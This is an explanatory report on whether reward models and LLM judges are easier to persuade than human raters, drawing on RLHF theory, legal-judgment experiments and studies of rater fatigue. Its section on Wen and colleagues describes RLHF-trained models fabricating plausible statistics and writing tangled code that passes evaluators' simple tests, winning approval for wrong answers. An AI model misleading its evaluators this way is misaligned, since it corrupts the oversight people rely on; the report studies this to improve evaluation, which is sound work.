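# Are reward models and LLM judges easier or harder to persuade than human raters?

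## What it means to persuade an evaluator, and how people and models are compared

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use evaluators to train and test them. An evaluator reads a model's answers and marks some as better than others. Developers train the model to give more answers like the preferred ones, then use further evaluations to rank it against its rivals. The evaluator may be a human rater, usually a paid person with limited time; a reward model, which is trained on people's choices to give an answer a numerical score; or an LLM judge, a general language model prompted to grade answers. Any of them can approve of an answer for a bad reason, such as its length or confident tone, and it is an open question whether machines do so more readily than people.

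### Where the evaluators sit in training

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first teach a language model to follow instructions. They then show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, record which answer each person prefers, and train a reward model on those choices. Finally, the language model, now called the policy, writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. People don't grade these new answers themselves, so their preferences reach the policy through the reward model.

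A reward model is typically a language model with its output layer swapped for one that produces a single number. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey, give the usual link between scores and choices, known as the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

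Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to win a comparison. An answer that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance of winning, and a two-point lead raises that to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only the differences between scores matter, because adding a hundred to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged. A reward model therefore ranks answers but doesn't determine whether any of them is right or wrong. The formula also doesn't include the reason for a choice, so if people tend to prefer longer answers, length raises the score in the same way that accuracy does.

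The policy is trained to maximize its score minus a penalty for moving far from the model it started as. Liu and colleagues explain that the score is only a proxy for quality, and without the penalty the policy may exploit the reward model's weaknesses.

An LLM can judge answers from a prompt alone, without being trained on choices. Lambert reprints a well-known prompt with instructions to act as an impartial judge of two answers and name a winner or a tie. It also includes instructions to disregard the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants, because its writers expected these to mislead a judge.

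An LLM judge can replace either the human raters or the reward model. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic uses for its Claude models, a language model replaces the raters. It reads two answers alongside a written principle and picks one, and its picks become the training data. A judge can also replace the reward model, for example by grading each answer against a rubric (a checklist written for that prompt), with the grades serving as the reward. Outside training, judges grade answers for benchmarks and leaderboards. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, attribute the popularity of LLM judges to low cost, scale and close alignment with human judgments, but warn that their adoption may be premature.

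### What counts as persuasion

Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, define persuasion as influence that appeals to someone's thinking or decision-making in a way the person could in principle resist. The definition covers both rational persuasion, which openly uses reasons and evidence, and manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, also use the term for both, but add that the effort must be intentional.

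An evaluator is persuaded when its verdict changes because of a persuasive cue, meaning something that does not bear on the quality being judged. This definition leaves out a rater who changes her mind on good evidence, but it covers an answer that wins undeservedly because it is long, even if nobody meant the length to persuade. It generalizes the idea in *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), in which persuasive language raises a judge's score without making the answer more correct. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) lists several candidate cues, including needless elaboration, length, a polite or emotional tone, and appeals to authoritative sources.

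Whether an evaluator should reward a feature of an answer depends on "the quality being judged". A worked explanation makes an answer more useful to a student, so a judge of helpfulness should reward it, but a judge of whether the final figure is right should not accept a wrong figure because of it. Citations are harder to classify. If a rater cannot check a claim but knows that claims with sources tend to be more accurate, trusting the source is reasonable, unless sources are being invented. Jones and Bergen concede that there may be no clear line between rational persuasion and manipulation, and give the selective use of facts as their example. *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* (2024) distinguishes convincing, which uses evidence and demonstration, from persuading, which uses rhetoric, but allows that the rhetoric may be sound.

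Experimenters can avoid much of this by using questions whose answers they already know. If an answer is wrong, anything that turned an evaluator's rejection into approval was misleading, however reasonable it seemed to the evaluator. This method doesn't work for matters of taste.

This report does not use agreement with people as its standard, because the human raters are themselves under examination. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias in an AI evaluator as any gap between its probability of preferring an answer and a human's. That definition makes sense for someone who wants a cheap substitute for human raters, but under it a judge that copied every human weakness would count as unbiased.

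### Two measures that come apart

A clean test holds the answer fixed and changes only the cue. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a good example. The judges see an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, with or without an explanation. Two controls check whether extra text alone sways them. One adds generic filler, and the other adds an explanation that belongs to a different question.

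Such a test yields two figures. The false approval rate, which statisticians call the false positive rate, is the share of wrong answers that an evaluator accepts as right. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes LLM judges in those terms. The persuasion effect is the change in verdicts when the experimenter adds a cue and changes nothing else. The invented numbers below show why neither figure can replace the other.

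| | Human rater | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Plain wrong answers accepted | 30% | 10% |
| Persuasive wrong answers accepted | 50% | 35% |
| Persuasion effect | 20 points | 25 points |

The cue sways the judge more than the human, but the judge is fooled less often both with and without it. For grading an exam full of slick answers, what matters is how often each is fooled with the cue (50 for the human, 35 for the judge), so the judge is the better choice. Someone worried about what a policy will learn should also consider the persuasion effect (20 for the human, 25 for the judge), because it measures how much the policy gains by dressing up a wrong answer, and here the policy gains more with the judge.

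Economists who study advertising and news media often use another measure, the persuasion rate, which Jun and Lee (2024) develop further in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences*. It divides the increase in approvals by the share of cases the evaluator would not have approved without the cue. Out of every 100 wrong answers, the human rater accepted 30 without the cue, and the cue won over 20 of the remaining 70, or 28.6%. The judge accepted 10 without the cue, and the cue won over 25 of the remaining 90, or 27.8%. By this measure, the human is slightly easier to persuade. Jun and Lee also calculate the share of approvals given with the cue that are due to it, which is 20 in 50 for the human and 25 in 35 for the judge. Both calculations assume that the cue never turns an approval into a rejection. A claim that one evaluator is "more persuadable" than another means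 little unless the measure is specified.

A low false approval rate is also easy to get by being strict. A judge that rejects everything scores a perfect zero. Cai and colleagues therefore include correct answers too, and borrow two quantities from signal detection theory. Let H be the share of right answers accepted and F the false approval rate, and let z convert a proportion into units of the normal curve. Then

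d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where d′ measures how well the evaluator tells right from wrong, and a lower c means a greater readiness to accept anything. Take the human rater again, whose F rises from 30% to 50%. Suppose she accepted 80% of right answers before the cue and about 91% after it. Her d′ stays at roughly 1.37, and she has simply become more lenient. Suppose instead that she accepted 80% both times. Then d′ falls to 0.84, and she has become worse at the job. A stricter pass mark would correct the leniency if every answer carried the cue. If only some do, they keep an unearned edge over the plain ones.

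Reward models rank answers rather than accept or reject them, so they have no exact equivalent of a false approval rate. The closest measure is the share of pairs in which the worse answer gets the higher score. Being stricter cannot lower this share, because one answer in each pair must score higher, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random error from systematic error. Random error varies unpredictably from item to item and makes verdicts less reliable. It comes from ambiguous texts, inconsistent people, or chance in how language models generate text. Systematic error pushes verdicts in the same direction each time, which makes them less valid, and collecting more verdicts does not correct it.

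Both human raters and LLM judges can make random and systematic errors. A tired rater may occasionally click the wrong button, which is a random error, but she may also start judging answers by length instead of checking facts, which is a systematic one. LLM judges can change their verdicts when asked the same thing twice. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, separates this run-to-run instability from steady biases, such as favouring the answer shown first, and notes that settings meant to make a model deterministic do not entirely remove the instability.

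Over thousands of comparisons, raters' random errors mostly average out, but a reward model learns a preference that many raters share as though it were quality. Liu and colleagues describe a common way to represent an unreliable rater, which is to multiply the score difference in the Bradley–Terry formula by a number β. As β approaches zero, the rater's choices approach coin flips, but for any positive β the rater is still more likely to choose the better answer. A reward model can therefore be more consistent than its raters and still be wrong where they share an error. It can also make its own mistakes on answers unlike any in its training data.

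A policy may end up producing those unfamiliar answers. Liu and colleagues stress that once someone optimises against a reward model, the relevant measure is its error on the answers that optimisation selects, not its average error on ordinary answers. Optimisation tends to select answers that the reward model overrates.

### How to put an evaluator to the test

The simplest experiment uses a single exposure, with no back-and-forth argument. The evaluator judges an answer with a cue attached, and the experimenter compares that verdict with the verdict on the same answer without the cue.

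In tests of sustained pressure, someone disputes the evaluator's verdict after it is given, repeats the objection or offers a counter-argument. The experimenter counts verdict flips, which are changes to the opposite verdict. The direction of a flip matters as much as the count, because an evaluator that drops a mistaken verdict when challenged has done well.

In the remaining kind of test, a search finds the cue instead of the experimenter choosing it. A light search is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from a model and keeps the one the evaluator scores highest. A heavier search trains a policy on the evaluator's scores over many rounds. Optimisation pressure is how strongly the search selects for high scores. Reward models are routinely used in such searches, but running one with human raters is slow and expensive, so like-for-like comparisons are hardest to get for this kind of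 test.

Good results on one test do not guarantee good results on another. Dementaviciute and colleagues similarly argue that for persuaders, a model's persuasiveness score in one setting reveals little about how persuasive it is on other tasks.

### The case for machines and the case against

The argument that models are harder to persuade than people starts from the limitations of human raters. Liu and colleagues note that annotators differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency. They also get tired, have moods and are often short of time. A language model evaluates its five-hundredth answer as thoroughly as its first. If cues work mainly because checking is laborious and a good impression is easy to make, then an evaluator that can check quickly and without tiring should be harder to fool.

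The opposing argument is that machines are brittle, share weaknesses and can be probed repeatedly. A phrase that no person would notice might shift a model's score. Copies of one model share every weakness, and different models may share many. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) points out that the usual defences, such as polling several judges or swapping the order of answers, reduce the variation among judges but leave their common biases in place. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) extends this concern to judges of different kinds. A policy in training can also be scored by a reward model as often as the computing budget allows, so it is likely to find even a rare weakness eventually. On this view, human raters are much harder to exploit because they disagree with one another and work limited hours.

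These arguments conflict less than they seem to. Not getting tired should help a model most when it judges a single attempt to persuade it, while brittleness and uniformity make it exploitable when an optimizer can search over many attempts. So the same reward model could be harder to mislead once than the people who trained it, but far easier to exploit over a million attempts.

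## A sympathetic defendant before federal judges and language models

Legal rulings are useful for comparing people with models because the law specifies much of what should influence them. A defendant's likeability has no bearing on whether a lower court applied the law correctly, so if it changes the ruling on appeal, it is a persuasive cue. Researchers gave one such appeal to federal judges, law students and a language model. The judges' rulings varied with how the defendant was portrayed, while the students and the model followed precedent.

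### The war-crimes appeal

The original experiment, reported in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016), tested 32 US federal judges and no AI (later papers give the number of judges as 31). Spamann and Klöhn took a real appeal from an international war-crimes tribunal, altered it slightly, and wrote briefs that focused on one easily understood point of law. The judges spent 55 minutes on the case.

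The four versions of the case differed only in whether the defendant came across as sympathetic or unsympathetic and whether an earlier ruling supported the lower court's decision or went against it. Each judge saw only one version. That earlier ruling was a weak precedent, so judges had some room to depart from it.

The rate at which judges upheld the decision differed by 45 percent between the two defendants, while the precedent had no detectable effect. In a survey, law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy but not the defendant's characteristics, so someone reading only the opinions could not have told what made the difference.

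If the 45 percent means percentage points, the gap is large but imprecisely measured. About 16 judges saw each defendant, which gives a rough 95% confidence interval of 15 to 75 points. The small sample is a bigger problem for the finding about precedent, because it could easily miss an effect of 30 points. The judges may have followed precedent more than the results suggest.

Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, compared the judges with 91 students from elite US law schools who received the same materials. The students showed the opposite pattern, with decisions that depended strongly on the law and not on sympathy.

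### GPT-4o in the judges' place

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not, so it resembled the students rather than the judges. Posner and Saran call GPT-4o a formalist, meaning a judge who applies the legal rules and disregards everything else.

They then tried to get GPT-4o to rule more like the judges. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025), a blog post that a Claude model drafted and they lightly edited, describes some of the prompts. One asked GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and another told it to consider sympathy. None of the prompts worked. Even when GPT-4o acknowledged the sympathetic facts, it dismissed them as legally irrelevant. The post concludes that formalism is deeply embedded in the model's architecture, but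 the experiment shows only that these prompts failed. Training on different examples might still have changed the model's behaviour.

A *Washington Post* column, excerpted in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, inferred that judges are "more easily swayed" by irrelevant factors than AI is. The columnist added that this might show either the judges' fallibility or their wisdom. But sympathy did not detectably sway the students either, so the experiment shows a difference between experienced judges and both the students and the AI, rather than a general difference between people and AI.

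The briefs did influence GPT-4o, which responded strongly to a precedent that the experimenters themselves describe as weak. An advocate would have done better to cite cases than to describe the defendant's good character. Courts already receive filings with fabricated citations, so it matters in practice whether GPT-4o would have followed an invented precedent just as readily.

### GPT-5 and a car accident

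Posner and Saran's follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, uses a larger experiment on a drier subject. The experiment comes from *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, in which Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied to a car accident. Each participant acted as a judge in Wyoming or South Dakota and had to choose between Kansas and Nebraska law.

The design had three factors with two settings each. The first was which answer the law favoured. The second was whether the judge had to apply a rule, such as "use the law of the place where the accident happened", or a standard, such as "use the law of the state most closely connected to the case", which leaves the judge more discretion. The third was which party attracted sympathy. This made eight versions of the case, and each went to seven or eight judges.

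Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law affected the judges' decisions, or that rules constrained the judges more than standards did. GPT-5 followed the law in every condition, whether it was applying a rule or a standard. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, reports that the human judges reached inconsistent outcomes and sometimes made factual or legal errors, while the AI models made no mistakes.

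This is good evidence that GPT-5 applies a legal test more reliably than busy judges do in under an hour. It is not evidence that GPT-5 is harder to sway with sympathy, because Klerman and Spamann found no sympathy effect among the judges. Their experiment had about twice as many judges as the war-crimes one, but it does not refute the earlier result, because the cases differ greatly and a war criminal probably arouses stronger feelings than a party to a traffic accident. Still, the claim that sympathy sways federal judges more than it sways models now rests on a single case and about 30 judges.

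### Whether the judges were wrong

Posner and Saran do not conclude that GPT-4o was the better judge. They reason that if experienced judges are generally better at the job than students, a model that rules like a student lacks something. "Would you want law students to be judges?" Posner asked in his lecture. Judges may depart from a rule because they can see that applying it strictly would be unjust. The blog post suggests using AI in cases where emotion might cloud human judgment, but Posner and Saran added a note by hand doubting that there are many such cases. *Silicon Formalism* counts any departure from the law as an error but also concedes that a judge applying a flexible standard may be using the discretion that standard allows.

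The disagreement is over what the judges were supposed to decide. If their task was to say what the law requires, sympathy for the defendant should not have swayed them, but it did. But if it was to reach a just result, the defendant's character may be a legitimate reason that a judge should not ignore.

The reply has some merit as a general view of judging, but this experiment gives it little support. The judges never defended their leniency or severity in writing, which they might have done if they had thought it justified. Spamann and Klöhn label the sympathy effect a bias. The 61 judges in the accident case also showed no trace of it, and some should have appeared if responding to sympathy were a settled part of judicial wisdom. Either way, the formalist is more attractive as an evaluator for checking whether answers are correct.

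Posner suggests that the model behaved this way because language models learn law from its "official story", the formal reasoning in published opinions, and not from the motives behind it. That fits the original experiment, where the judges swayed by the defendant wrote opinions about precedent. A model trained on millions of such opinions would learn that precedent, not sympathy, decides cases. If this is right, GPT-4o ignored the defendant's character because legal writing treats it as irrelevant, and there is no reason to expect the same resistance to cues that legal writing doesn't rule out.

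### Consistent verdicts with the same biases

Two other comparisons with people in legal roles also found the models more consistent. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared the sentences that GPT, Gemini and Claude models and 123 retired judges gave offenders in two fictional cases of rape and violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' did. They were also closer to the judges' average than the individual judges' sentences were, which the study treats as a sign of greater accuracy.

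That last step is weak because a model can come close to the average sentence without weighing the facts. Suppose judges give sentences spread evenly from 4 to 12 years, with an average of 8. A model that always gives 9 years is closer to the average than most of the judges. The average also includes any bias the judges share. Less disparity is valuable in itself, because two people who commit the same crime should get similar sentences, but we can learn little from it about what would raise or lower the model's sentence.

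The second comparison, described in NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors*, did look at such influences. In a study led by the psychologist Pekka Santtila, GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted as jurors in sexual assault cases. The models varied less than human jurors and needed more convincing before they found a defendant guilty. But they reproduced some of the human jurors' biases, judging White defendants more harshly and believing more strongly in guilt when the alleged victim had reported the crime sooner.

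A defendant's race should not count as evidence, though the timing of a report might. Race still affected the models' verdicts in a trial, whereas another legally irrelevant fact about a defendant did not affect GPT-4o's decision in an appeal. The higher threshold for guilt makes convictions rarer for all defendants but does not remove the difference by race.

### The order of the evidence

Sympathy is also an easy cue to recognise, so GPT-4o could identify and disregard it. The order of the evidence is harder to notice, and it should make no difference either, because the same facts support the same conclusion in any order.

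*Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on simplified versions of six real Polish criminal cases. Each case had one passage suggesting guilt and one suggesting innocence, and the experimenters varied which came first. After both passages, evaluators rated the probability of guilt from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). In roughly half the trials, they also gave a rating after the first passage. Each model gave 720 final ratings. The human figures come from an earlier experiment in which 120 people, including judges, prosecutors, defence attorneys and people without legal training, gave 715 final ratings.

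| Mean final rating of guilt | People | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rating, evidence of innocence last | 4.54 | 3.54 | 4.79 |
| One rating, evidence of guilt last | 5.38 | 4.77 | 5.02 |
| **Effect of order** | **0.84** | **1.23** | **0.23** |
| Two ratings, evidence of innocence last | 4.00 | 4.24 | 4.75 |
| Two ratings, evidence of guilt last | 5.77 | 6.04 | 5.35 |
| **Effect of order** | **1.77** | **1.80** | **0.60** |

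All three gave more weight to whatever came last. GPT-4o, which had disregarded the sympathetic defendant, was at least as sensitive to order as the people were. GPT-5.2 was about a third as sensitive. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but order swayed GPT-5.2 clearly less than it swayed people.

Asking people for an early rating increased the effect of the later evidence, whether it pointed to guilt or innocence. Asking GPT-4o for one raised its final rating of guilt whichever passage came last, while asking GPT-5.2 did so mainly when the evidence of guilt came last. Having GPT-4o give a preliminary assessment would therefore make defendants look guiltier for no good reason.

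Bessis and colleagues tried to reduce these effects with three prompts, which told the models to act as a legal expert, to reason carefully, or to be ready to justify their rating. Telling GPT-4o to reason carefully reduced its order effect by about 0.3 points, but telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its rating increased its order effect by about 0.4. No prompt removed the effect from either model. Lowering the randomness of the models' output barely changed the average ratings, so the bias is systematic.

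The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, which had to reply with only a number, without writing out any reasoning first. They also read the cases in English translation, whereas the human participants were Polish.

### Better advocates, and arguments in a different order

Judges in court usually hear two sides, each trying to win. Suttle and Lillis (2026) built an experiment around this in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*. They chose 15 appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, in which at least one judge had dissented. A dissent suggests that competent experts can disagree about the right answer.

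Four models acted as advocates: GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case. Twenty judge set-ups, some of them the same model with more or less reasoning, then read the facts, the legal question and one argument per side, and picked a winner. Since each advocate argued both sides equally often on average, its win rate should have been near 50% if the quality of the arguments made no difference. Suttle and Lillis define persuadability as the distance from that figure. If two advocates win m₁ and m₂ of their n contests against each other, then

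persuadability = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

which is 0 if they win equally often and 0.5 if one of them always wins. An advocate that wins three-quarters of the time gives a value of 0.25.

Every judge set-up was persuadable to some degree. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the more successful advocate won between 58% and about 70% of the time, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and 90% of the time. The large proprietary models were less persuadable than most, with averages of 60% to 63%, but the better advocate in the most uneven pairing still won 66% to 79% of their verdicts.

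A low persuadability score can be a bad sign, however. GPT-5-nano, a small model, had the lowest average persuadability when set to minimal reasoning. When Suttle and Lillis repeated some of the trials with the parties and their arguments in the opposite order, this model changed its verdict 58% of the time. When it read only an argument against its original decision, it changed that decision in 82% of trials. It seemed independent because it could not tell the stronger argument from the weaker. The larger models behaved differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, changed its decision in only 7% to 11% of the one-sided trials, which suggests that it was keeping to its own assessment of the case.

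GPT-5-nano shows that an evaluator unmoved by a cue is not necessarily harder to persuade. An evaluator can ignore a cue because it treats the cue as irrelevant, or because it responds little to the differences between the answers. In the war-crimes appeal, GPT-4o used precedent consistently, which rules out the second explanation. A test that varied only sympathy could not have ruled it out.

Persuadability is not always a fault, since a better argument may contain a better legal point, and a judge should respond to that. To separate content from style, Suttle and Lillis had the same model argue against itself and gave one copy the arguments that the lawyers had used in the real case. That copy won more often in all eight match-ups, though usually by a small margin. Content therefore accounts for some of the effect, but the experiment does not measure how much is due to rhetoric.

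Reversing the order of the arguments is a cleaner test, because it adds no legal content. It changed between 11% and 58% of verdicts, and eight of the 20 set-ups significantly favoured either the first or the second party. Some of these verdicts would have changed even if the order had stayed the same. If a model departs from its usual answer with probability q, two fresh runs disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). Without any arguments to read, Gemini 3.1 Pro on its lower reasoning setting gave its usual answer 89% of the time, so two runs could disagree in up to 20% of trials by chance. Reversing the order changed only 11% of its verdicts, which is no sign that order affected them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its higher setting gave its usual answer 97% of the time, so chance explains changes in at most 6% of its verdicts. Since 18% changed, the order very probably did affect them.

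All four Qwen set-ups favoured the advocate who made more arguments, by up to 59% to 41%, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured the one who made fewer. Because the models do not all err in the same direction, a panel of different models might cancel out some of the error. Submissions that relied mainly on the wording of the law also did better than those that relied mainly on its purpose. But this may be because advocates appeal to purpose when the wording is against them and their case is already weak.

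This experiment has little human data. Two law graduates read 180 pairs of arguments and picked the one in each pair that they thought more likely to persuade a judge. Both graduates ranked GPT-5.1 highest, as the model judges did. The model judges also consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked it lowest. The model judges may have been responding to something the graduates did not value. But the graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs, when about 90 agreements would be expected by chance, so it is hard to be confident.

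The graduates also did not decide the cases, so there is no human persuadability score to compare with the models' scores. Suttle and Lillis note that most such comparisons use paid survey respondents, whereas a legal AI would replace senior lawyers and judges. Posner and Saran could use real judges' decisions, but those judges faced a sympathetic defendant rather than a better advocate.

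## Raters short of time, and answers trained to win approval

Training can unintentionally make a model more persuasive, because a convincing argument can earn approval even when the answer is wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, their models were right about as often as before, but people approved many more of the wrong answers.

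### Wrong answers before and after training

The experiment used two tasks with known answers. The first used questions from QuALITY about passages several thousand words long. The model chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. Three to five people without a time limit had already determined which answer was right. The second task used programming problems from APPS. The model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's unit tests (automatic checks of its output). Problems had about 34 tests on average.

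For the questions, Wen and colleagues trained the model against two reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. For programs, the researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded each program for passing the two easiest tests. They based this rule on the evaluators' own testing, which averaged 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot. The rule's correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two evaluators and only 0.49 for actual correctness.

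In the question task, 35 freelancers judged the answers, with three minutes for each and the passage in front of them. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. The evaluators did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training, and nobody saw the same question twice.

| Task and training reward | False approval rate before | After | Change in points | All verdicts wrong, before | After |
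|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on verdicts about arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The rises of 24.1% and 18.3% in the paper's summary are percentage points. In relative terms, wrong answers won approval about 60% more often in both cases. When judging answers from training against the first reward model, evaluators did worse than random guessing.

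The rises measure the overall effect of training, not persuasion effects in the strict sense. Wen and colleagues compared only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, but the two wrong answers could differ in any respect, so the experiment does not isolate a single cue.

The evaluators kept up their effort, using their full three minutes on the questions and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds against 540). The increase in errors was also widespread. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, made more errors when judging the trained model's output.

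In a further run, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model only for being correct. It became more accurate, and false approvals rose much less. When it answered questions, its arguments were often unconvincing, and evaluators tended to mark themselves as unsure. So the extra false approvals came from the choice of reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

### How the wrong answers got through

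The question-answering model made up evidence both before and after training. Before training, this evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and an argument might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After training, the made-up evidence included plausible statistics that evaluators cited as their reason for agreeing. The arguments also defended the same answer throughout, and their fallacies were harder to spot.

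The trained model's programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators could not easily find errors by reading them and relied on their own simple tests, which the programs tended to pass. On one problem, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the APPS tests, while the original model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the APPS tests. The trained model's programs also contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Some of this is closer to obstruction than to persuasion, because evaluators approve the code when its errors are hard to find.

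### A flawed training set-up

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a re-examination presented in 2026, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that bugs in the training may explain much of the original paper's result. The reward models for the question task received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right without being able to check it. The model in training received only the opening of each passage, which Chandna and colleagues estimate was too little to determine the answer in 86% to 88% of cases. When they reran the training, the model learned to pick the same option, A or B, about 98% of the time.

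Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with the full passages and a newer model, which they let reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose with it. When they went back to incomplete passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and did not fall as the reward rose. They interpret this as an absence of reward hacking. But in the original experiment, people were misled even though accuracy stayed roughly level. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations, so they cannot say how often people would have approved the new models' wrong answers.

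Wen and colleagues defend the set-up as realistic in a reply posted with the critique on the forum LessWrong. They write that many developers cut long inputs to save computing power, and that hiding the passage imitates human raters who have no time to check a long article. The second defence is weak as a description of ordinary training, because a developer who wanted correct answers would give the reward model the text.

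The programming result has held up better. The software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

These faults weaken the claim that standard training teaches models to mislead people, but they do less damage to the finding about the evaluators. The freelancers had the passage and still approved about two-thirds of the wrong answers they were shown.

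### Weaknesses that people and reward models share

During training, the model learned only from the reward, so it could have ended up exploiting a quirk of the reward model that no person shares. People spot such answers at once. Wen and colleagues mention an earlier case of this kind, in which a model trained to score well on an automatic measure of summaries wrote barely readable ones.

Answers trained to win approval from a reward model also won over people. People's false approval rate rose by about 24 percentage points, whether the reward model had learned from verdicts on arguments or from general chat. This is probably because both judged arguments in much the same way. The reward models could not see the text, so they could go only by how plausible an argument sounded, and people with three minutes to search several thousand words seem to have done much the same. Replacing hurried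 raters with a reward model trained on human choices would therefore not remove this error.

The programming task shows the overlap less directly, because Wen and colleagues designed its reward to copy how their evaluators checked code. They did not report for either task how often the reward favoured a wrong answer over a right one on the same items, so their experiment shows that the weaknesses overlap, but not whether people or reward models are easier to fool.

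### Fatigue, haste, mood and pay

Wen and colleagues never varied the three-minute limit, so their study can't show whether it made raters easier to persuade. Other studies have varied raters' working conditions, but most measured accuracy or agreement rather than resistance to persuasion.

The best evidence on fatigue comes from language testing. Ling, Mollaun and Xi (2014), in *A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters*, compared 72 raters on four work schedules. The raters scored about 14,000 spoken answers from the TOEFL English test, including 5,446 whose correct scores were already known. Those with shorter shifts or shorter sessions were on average more accurate, consistent and productive. A six-hour shift split into three two-hour sessions gave the best accuracy and consistency. Accuracy was high overall, so tired raters were only somewhat worse at the job.

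The decline can look much steeper over weeks. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana. Agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Runs of identical labels grew longer, which suggests that the students were paying less attention. They also worked faster, but most of the speed-up came before agreement dropped, and quick labels were no more disputed than slow ones.

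Fatigue may not be the cause. Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of one another, and 0.65 on tweets they labelled more than a day apart. The students took more days to label later batches, which coincided with deadlines and exams. With only three people and no control group, the effects of tiredness can't be separated from those of a busy timetable. Agreement also doesn't show whether the labels were accurate.

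Not all raters drift as they work through a batch. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in research papers, two annotators each labelled 80 items twice without knowing it. One gave the same label both times for 61 items, and the other did so for 67. The share of items that the second annotator called annoying jumped between batches labelled on different days but stayed flat within each batch.

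Time pressure has a small measured effect on how well people use AI advice. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), it slightly lowered people's accuracy and led them to rely more on an AI system's advice when they should not have. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) reports that, under time pressure, people who saw the AI's recommendation before deciding were quicker but followed bad advice more often than people who saw it afterwards. A rater reading a confident argument is in a similar position, though the AI in these experiments gave advice and was not itself being evaluated.

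*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) notes that the standard preference datasets do not record how long raters took, so nobody can use them to check whether raters favour glib answers when they hurry.

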